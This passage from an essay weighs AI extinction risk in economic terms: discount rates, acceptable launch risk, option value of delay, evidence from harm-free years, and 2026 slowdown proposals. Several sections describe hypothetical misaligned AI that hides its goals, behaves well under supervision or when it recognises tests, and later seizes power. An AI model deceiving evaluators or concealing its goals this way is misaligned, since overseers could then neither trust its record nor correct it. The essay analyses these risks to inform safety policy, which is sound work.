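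When η is 1.5, ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so faster growth only gets them there sooner. A very patient planner gives this temporary gain little weight against permanent extinction, so the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% at a discount rate of 3% to 0.08% at 0.2%. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures show that this is often untrue when η is above 1.

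### How high is the ceiling?

The planner's decisions depend heavily on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. The next table keeps the discount rate at 3% and growth at 30%.

| η | Is there a ceiling? | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 20 years | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | No | 42 years | 45% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 196 years | 0.28% |
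| 2 | Yes | 379 years | 0.001% |

Raising η from 1 to 1.5 reduces the acceptable immediate risk by a factor of about 160. When η is 0.7, the fast-growing future has infinite value, so the planner would take any chance of reaching it.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of η above 1 because most studies of how individuals handle risk find them. But they warn that nobody knows whether a number that describes how people spread their spending over time also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and think these people may be unusually willing to take risks. A low η could represent these decision-makers' preferences better, but that wouldn't make it right for everyone else.

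Another problem is that, when η is 1.5, the figures in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that people today already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that any amount of consumption could give them. Even limitless wealth would then improve their lives by only half a percent, which is why the planner won't risk much for it.

This happens because the tables set consumption today at about 47,000 times what people need to survive. If survival costs $500 a year, that implies the average person spends more than $23 million a year. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. By comparison, a statistical life worth $10 million, spread evenly over 40 years, comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the annual consumption of someone who spends $42,000 a year.

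If we instead set today's consumption so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, with ρ at 3% and η at 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate risk of about 16%, or certain extinction after 63 years. The claim that a superintelligence must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends on η and on a doubtful assumption about present living standards.

The exchange rate between early and late extinction is much more reliable. In the revised version, discounting at 3% a year for 63 years gives e^(-0.03 × 63), or about 15%, which is close to the acceptable immediate risk of 16%. The discount rate also matters as much as before. At 0.2%, the revised planner would still reject certain extinction at any time in the next 1,500 years.

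Someone could defend a stricter limit by arguing that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves. The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to protect themselves, so it is a poor measure of how much they want humanity to continue.

### How much is safety worth?

Jones returned to the subject in 2025 to ask how much society should spend on reducing the risk. The value of a statistical life suggests a large amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A programme that removed only a hundredth of that risk would be worth $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion if everyone in the world valued their life at $10 million.

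Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people should give up every year, for ever, to make a risky AI safe. They set η at 1, which gives lower figures than their preferred value of 1.5 would.

| Danger removed | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | Over 99.9% | 92% | 27% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 98% | 87.5% | 81% |

The discount rate affects the first row much more because the danger there is a century away. At 5%, people would pay three times as much to remove a 10% chance of dying now as to remove certain extinction in 100 years.

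These shares are less extreme than they look, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, someone who gives up 92% of their consumption is only about eight years behind where they would have been. People today could not survive giving up 92% of their consumption.

The calculation also assumes that the money removes the danger completely. Growiec and Prettner compare their results with an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and conclude that the world invests far too little. That seems right for 2020, when $50 million was less than a cent per person. But how much more to spend depends on how much danger each extra dollar removes, which their model doesn't estimate.

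### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive today. He thinks building a superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which critics of AI often compare it. His reason is that everyone alive will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

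The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that, after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

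This is true whenever x is below 97.1%. The threshold is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

With a discount rate (δ) of 3%, the 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 years count as only 33 because most of them are so far away. By Bostrom's formula, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were twice as good as life today, the limit would be 72%.

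### When to launch

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Waiting one year reduces it by five percentage points, which is worth 70 years of life per person. About 2.5% of people will die during that year and lose their half-chance of another 1,400 years, but the average loss is only 17.5 years per person, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year of safety work gains only 14 years of life per person and loses about 31, so it would have been better to launch earlier.

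In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m0 - m1)/(m0 + δ + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the rate after it, and r is again the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With no discounting, P is 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. A higher δ lowers P, so people should wait longer. At 3%, P is 15% and the best wait is 11.3 years.

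This formula assumes that life after the launch is longer than life today but no better. If it is also better, Bostrom finds that discounting can have the opposite effect. The table gives the best waiting time for the same example, with the risk at launch in brackets. The last row applies his formulas to a life ten times as good.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
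| As good as life today | 9.4 years (19%) | 11.3 years (15%) |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years (19%) | 6.7 years (25%) |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years (19%) | 4.1 years (32%) |

If only the length of life is at stake, an impatient person has little reason to hurry. The extra years would come at the end of a normal lifespan, while a failed launch would take away years they could enjoy soon. But if life would improve immediately after the launch, an impatient person has more reason to hurry, because each year of waiting postpones the improvement.

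When safety work makes slow progress, discounting can favour very long delays. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 14 years without discounting and 76 years with a discount rate of 3%. Most people alive today would die during a 76-year wait, but they would still do better to wait, because at that discount rate their ordinary lives are worth more to them than a poor chance of a very long life.

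The best date also varies between people. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. Under his formula without discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, which takes about four months in the first example. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually favour an earlier date, since they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one.

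In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once the system exists and researchers can test it directly. Bostrom therefore recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing before its full release, often for a few months to a few years.

### If the launch kills people decades later

Bostrom's model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone immediately. The result is very different if a misaligned AI first cures diseases and ageing, perhaps to win people's trust, and kills everyone later.

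Suppose the AI is certain to kill everyone 50 years after the launch, as in scenario B if the launch and the takeover happen together. If people alive at the launch had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old until then, they would live another 49 years on average, compared with 40 without the AI. Someone who counts only these people's years of life should therefore prefer to build the AI, even though it is certain to cause human extinction. Building it and not building it break even if extinction comes about 41 years after the launch, or 27 years with δ at 3%.

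At the same 3% rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner wouldn't accept certain extinction less than 196 years away. This is because their AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, and because their planner cares whether anyone is alive after the present generation has died. So whether a delay makes extinction acceptable can depend more on whether later generations count than on the discount rate.

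The break-even date also assumes that the AI does provide the medicine. Without it, people alive today would gain no extra years.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations. Haggstrom cares about their interests, which Bostrom's earlier work helped to make central to the debate about extinction. Bostrom says that he leaves their interests for future work, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks this disclaimer is inadequate, because Bostrom chose which analysis to publish first and leaders of AI companies may use it to justify going faster.

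Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't defend this perspective as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also thinks that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

That defence is reasonable, but even modest concern for later generations greatly changes the best launch date. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make human survival more likely. By Bostrom's formula without discounting, they could then wait about 20 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

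Haggstrom also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he allows for this by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before. In the example where life becomes twice as good and δ is 3%, this lengthens the best wait only from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

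People also care about their families. Bostrom replies that this may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people might want to hurry for their parents and grandparents. Haggstrom points out that this covers only people already alive. Scheffler argues that people need humanity to outlive them, which gives people alive today a reason of their own to avoid extinction.

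Even if an early launch were in everyone's interest, people might have a right to refuse it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when an operation is likely to succeed. Haggstrom argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

The model also treats immediate death as the worst possible result. A misaligned AI, or a small group of people who controlled an aligned one, might instead keep everyone alive in misery. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. If one failure in ten had this result and the rest killed everyone immediately, it would fall to 88%. Bostrom points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the acceptable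 chance of misalignment could be even higher than his figures, but that is true only if the survivors have lives worth living.

Adding up years of life also ignores how they are distributed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. The same calculation would then favour killing 97% of the world's population to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, since that averages 42 years per person. Hardly anyone would accept that. A shared gamble is easier to defend because everyone has the same chance of benefiting, but the sum doesn't account for that fairness.

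Finally, ordinary research or weaker AI systems might produce effective treatments for ageing, which Bostrom agrees would make it better to wait. If they raised the average remaining lifespan to 200 years, the best wait in the undiscounted example would increase from nine years to 24, and the risk at launch would be 4%.

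## Can we wait until the harm shows itself?

People in scenario C live alongside a misaligned superintelligence for 300 years before it kills them. With that much time, it may seem sensible to wait for signs of trouble before acting. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a similar view when he compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued against waiting by comparing the risk to an asteroid. If astronomers found one that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. When to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the harm will happen.

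Ng's comparison also suggests that the problem is unlikely to arise, since nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Russell considers this a false analogy, because people are already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Since then, many people have come to expect superintelligence much sooner. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI powerful enough to transform the world could be two years away, as Semafor reported. That November, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes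 in *Quickly, There’s No Time* how several forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier. He sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, and thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

These forecasts may be wrong, but the argument from distance now needs a defence that it didn't seem to need when Ng made his remark. The argument from improbability is separate, because someone can expect superintelligence in 2028 and still think it will probably be harmless.

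### Counting back from the deadline

In all three scenarios, the point of no return is 2041. If it takes ten years to find a way to make superintelligence safe and get everyone to use it, people have to start by 2031. If it takes twenty years, they should have started by 2021. Someone who counted back twenty years from the deaths in scenario C would start in 2321, which is 280 years after the last chance to prevent them.

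Nobody knows when the deadline is or how long the work will take. Suppose the point of no return is equally likely to be 2031, 2041 or 2061, and the work is equally likely to take five, ten or twenty years. People who start in 2026 then have a 67% chance of finishing in time. That chance falls to 44% if they start in 2036 and to 22% if they start in 2046.

Since we don't know when the danger will come, a plan can go wrong by assuming either too much time or too little. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback if things take longer. A company that abandoned all its slow research to prepare for next year would be poorly prepared if the danger came in 2040.

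The work includes politics as well as research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If researchers found a reliable safety method in 2040 but governments took three years to agree to require it, the requirement would come too late for a 2041 deadline.

An asteroid is also easier to plan for because astronomers can calculate when it will arrive. With a misaligned superintelligence, nobody may notice the point of no return, particularly if people lose control by gradually becoming dependent on AI. Waiting for visible harm is therefore risky even for people willing to act quickly once they see it.

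### Keeping an option open

Waiting can be a good idea if it delays a step that nobody can undo. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately Claude Henry, showed why. Suppose a government can turn an ancient forest into farmland. It knows roughly what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth, since some of the plants might provide new medicines. If it keeps the forest, it can still clear it later, but it cannot undo the clearing. Keeping the forest therefore has extra value if the government will learn more about the forest's worth in the meantime.

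OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this extra value as the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The same reasoning applies to releasing a superintelligence. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being aligned, in which case releasing it now is worth 100 (in arbitrary units), and a 20% chance of being misaligned, in which case releasing it loses 300. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit of an aligned system to 90. Each row of the table is one path through the decision tree.

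| Choice | If aligned (80%) | If misaligned (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | -300 | 20 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 90 | -300 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if aligned | 90 | 0 | 72 |

Someone who had to make a permanent choice today would release the system, since releasing it is worth 20 and never releasing it is worth nothing. But if a few years of research would reveal whether the system is aligned, waiting is worth 72.

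Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, separates the benefit of learning from the cost of delay by comparing two people who both wait. One of them chooses after learning the truth, and the other has to decide in advance what to do after the wait. The difference between them is

option value = E[max(release, don't release)] - max(E[release], E[don't release])

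where E means the expected value. The first term is 72 and the second is 12, so learning is worth 60. The delay itself costs 8, because releasing the system later without learning anything is worth 12 instead of 20. The net gain from waiting is therefore 52. Fisher shows that the option value can never be negative, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. A person who learns something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

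The research doesn't have to be perfect for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose it never flags an aligned system as misaligned but catches only half of misaligned ones. Waiting is then worth 42, twice as much as releasing the system now. In this example, waiting is better as long as the research catches more than about 13% of misaligned systems. If it catches none, people lose 8 by waiting, which fits the OECD's point that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

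The result also depends on the release being irreversible. If people could switch off a misaligned system after it had done only 20 units of damage, releasing it now would be worth 76, and there would be no reason to wait.

### The case for acting later

Some people use the same theory to argue for delaying AI regulation. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators have an option too, since they can act now or wait until they know more. A hasty law might address the wrong problem, and American regulators can already use consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

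This is a good argument about many AI laws. A government that had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2021 would probably have had to rewrite them. But the argument depends on which mistake is harder to correct. The OECD notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily undo the warming. The same is true of AI policy. A bad law can destroy companies and delay useful medicines, and some of that damage is permanent, but a legislature can repeal the law, while it can't reverse a takeover by a superintelligence. Rinehart adds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is true only if people detect the danger while they can still stop it.

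Money spent on safety may also achieve more later. Safety researchers can learn more by studying a powerful system than by guessing what one will be like, and much of their early work may concern designs that nobody builds. Suppose a million dollars spent on safety in 2036 will achieve three times as much as a million spent in 2026. Even if there is a 30% chance that the deadline passes before 2036, a donor does better to wait, because the expected benefit is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 times that of spending the money now. Spending everything now is better only if that chance is above two-thirds.

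That example treats all safety work alike. Some work, such as testing a particular model, can wait. Other work, such as training researchers or negotiating treaties, is slow however much people spend on it, and it makes later spending more effective. A sensible donor would fund the slow work now and save some money for the rest.

Distant problems are sometimes solved without special effort. For example, companies have commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions, because few customers would buy a system that didn't. This gives some reassurance about faults that customers notice, but much less about a system that works well for decades and then turns harmful, because that fault wouldn't reduce sales until it was too late.

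Another reason to move quickly is that people may have to use a system to find out what is wrong with it. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whatever people decide. A botanist can study a standing forest, but some effects of AI may appear only when millions of people use it.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this with two periods. Suppose that using AI fully for one period brings a benefit of 1, that a harmful AI would also do 4 units of damage, and that people give the second period 90% of the weight of the first. With only one period, they should use the AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. With two periods and the option to stop, they should accept a chance of up to 39%, because they learn from using the AI whether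 to continue. (Gans's printed formula for this threshold has a minus sign where his derivation gives a plus.) If they can't stop, they should adopt it fully right away only if the chance is below 15%.

Learning about a system by using it is a good reason to release a new translation program quickly, but not to give a superintelligence control of the power grid, because people might not discover that it is misaligned until they can no longer switch it off.

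### What do ten quiet years prove?

Suppose people use a powerful AI for ten years and it harms nobody. This is some evidence that it is aligned, and Gans's model includes this assumption as the principle that "no news is good news". The strength of the evidence depends on whether a misaligned system would have done visible harm by then.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 superintelligent systems are misaligned, and that 90% of misaligned systems would do visible harm within ten years. After ten years, 180 have done so, which leaves 20 misaligned systems among the 820 that have done no visible harm. The chance that any one of those 820 is misaligned is therefore only 2.4%, down from 20%. But if just 10% of misaligned systems would do visible harm in that time, 180 of the remaining 980 are misaligned, and the chance is still 18%.

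This is an application of Bayes's rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when they get new evidence. If p is the chance beforehand that the system is misaligned, and q is the chance that a misaligned system would have done visible harm by now, then

chance of misalignment after a quiet period = p(1 - q) / (p(1 - q) + 1 - p)

The formula assumes that aligned systems never do harm.

| Chance of misalignment beforehand | After ten quiet years, if q is 90% | If q is 50% | If q is 10% |
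|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |

Ten harmless years should therefore greatly reassure someone who thinks that misaligned systems would be clumsy or impatient, but hardly change the mind of someone who expects them to wait until they are strong. In Gans's model, q equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted the AI, so a period of nearly universal use without visible harm would settle whether the AI is dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for a system that makes biased hiring decisions, but not for one that has a reason to hide its goals.

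Someone who doesn't know which kind of misaligned system to expect will find the first quiet years more reassuring than later ones. Suppose half of misaligned systems are impatient, with a 90% chance of doing visible harm in each decade, and half are patient, with a 10% chance. One quiet decade lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to 11%. A second lowers it only to 9%, because nearly all the misaligned systems still quiet after one decade are patient. The same thing happened with unknown extinction hazards, where the lowest hazard mattered most in the long run.

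A record without harm may also come from circumstances unlike the ones that matter. A cashier who has handled small sums in front of a camera for ten years without stealing may be honest, or he may expect to be caught. His record doesn't show what he would do alone in the vault. An AI's record under close supervision is similarly weak evidence about what it would do after a takeover. Companies also replace their models so often that a ten-year record would mostly describe older systems. But frequent replacement also gives a misaligned system less reason to wait, which raises q.

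Some dangers might be easier to see coming. In a 2023 essay, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that a rogue AI would need people until machines ran the mines, ships, power plants and chip factories. Automating these would take a long time, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. If they are right, people can watch for automated factories and worry less about an AI's hidden goals.

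These checkpoints would be useful, and governments should decide in advance what they will do at each one. But a checkpoint protects people only if they are willing to stop there. A country that has automated most of its factories will profit from the next one too, and its rivals may already be building theirs. Ten years of harmless AI would make stopping even harder, since most voters would see no reason to stop.

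Even the reassuring result may leave too much risk. A 2.4% chance that eight billion people will die means about 195 million expected deaths, and an 18% chance means nearly 1.5 billion. The quiet decade can justify a large change in what people believe, but it doesn't make it safe to stop looking.

### Buying time in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research, meaning AI that develops better AI. Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and legal tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

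Building tools to slow AI before they are needed has option value, because governments can then use them if necessary but don't have to. Fist and Khan support such preparations for this reason in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They stress that slowing AI could delay cures and other benefits, so they favour steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

Others wanted a real slowdown. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down without stopping. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Alberto's *The AI Industry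 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the idea at the time.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei also proposed a law for the whole industry that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

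People would learn very little by only watching the model for a few weeks or months. Suppose they start with a 20% estimate that it is misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 90% chance of doing visible harm within ten years, with the same risk every day. A misaligned model would have only a 5.5% chance of doing visible harm within 90 days, so three months without any would lower the estimate from 20% to 19%. After 14 days, it would still be almost exactly 20%.

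The wait is more useful if people spend it testing the model. If the tests catch half of misaligned models, passing them lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 20% to 11%, and if they catch 90%, the chance falls to 2.4%. People could learn as much from three months of good tests as from ten years without visible harm in the optimistic case.

Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that reports from late 2026 found leading models can often recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. Suppose half of misaligned models recognise a test and behave well, and the test catches 90% of the rest. It then catches 45% of misaligned models, and passing it lowers the chance that a model is misaligned only to 12%. More tests would help a lot if each had a separate chance of fooling the model, but repeating one type of test adds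 nothing if the model can recognise every test of that type.

Waiting also helps even if we learn nothing about the model. A misaligned model that helps build its successor might pass its goals on to a more powerful system that people are less able to correct. Keeping the model away from that work for 90 days postpones this danger, and may postpone the point of no return. It also gives researchers three more months to improve the tests.

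The disadvantage of waiting depends on who else waits. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days while the others continued could lose its lead. A law requiring them all to wait would solve this problem within the United States. But Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. One 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that, and a wait before every generation of models could use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or the United States could hold it back.

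Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes it nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection is fair, because Anthropic would need evidence of the danger before it stopped, and a misaligned model that recognises its tests might not provide any.

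### Present victims and later ones

AI already harms people. It helps criminals make convincing fakes, and biased systems affect decisions about people's lives. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The Indian Express reports that the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell made a similar objection that year to an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

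Richards and colleagues give the most detailed case for putting present harms first. These harms are well documented, and people have already proposed remedies. Forecasts become much less reliable the further ahead they reach, so plans based on them may be useless. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Measures against a distant catastrophe can also conflict with other aims. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might keep them away from dangerous users, but it would also make them harder for outsiders to examine and could protect large companies from competition.

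There is also a question of fairness, because research on harm centuries from now does not help a worker who loses her job to software this year. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) argues that AI's immediate effects could be much more serious in poorer countries, and that we should ask whose livelihood people have in mind when they call extinction the most important risk.

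Certainty, known remedies and fairness are good reasons to spend money on present harms, but none of them depends on the idea that a harm matters more because it is happening now. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to prevent the deaths in scenario C, the first two would also be reasons to use it.

There is also no rivalry where one measure helps with both problems. Richards and colleagues, who don't think human extinction from AI should be a global priority, still support research on detecting manipulative AI and on giving AI a sense of ethics, because it would help people soon. They also think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of nuclear command. Independent inspectors inside AI companies could look for both biased decisions and signs of deception. If smaller harms accumulate into a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh suggests, dealing with today's harms is one way to prevent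 it.

Some measures that reduce immediate harm do nothing to prevent later harm. An audit that compares how a system treats men and women won't show whether the system would seize power years later, and retraining unemployed workers won't stop somebody from stealing a powerful model. A government that funded only measures with immediate benefits would therefore leave some of the later danger unaddressed.

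In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about either existential risk from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

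The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
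| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | -0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

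This is good evidence against the claim that people can only worry about one kind of harm at a time, but weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose what goes into it. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while critics worry about years of press coverage and research funding.

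Attention to present harms might even help people who are mainly worried about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not led to lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer problems, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If so, a campaigner who wants inspectors in AI companies before 2041 may do better to talk about jobs than extinction.

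When the two causes compete for money, they are hard to compare because their benefits are so different. If $10 million reduced the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a million, it would prevent 8,000 deaths on average, but nobody could measure such a small change, even afterwards. Spending the same money on helping victims of AI fraud might save no lives, but a government could count the people helped. It would be reasonable to fund both, and to give more to fraud victims if nobody could explain how the other spending was supposed to reduce the risk.
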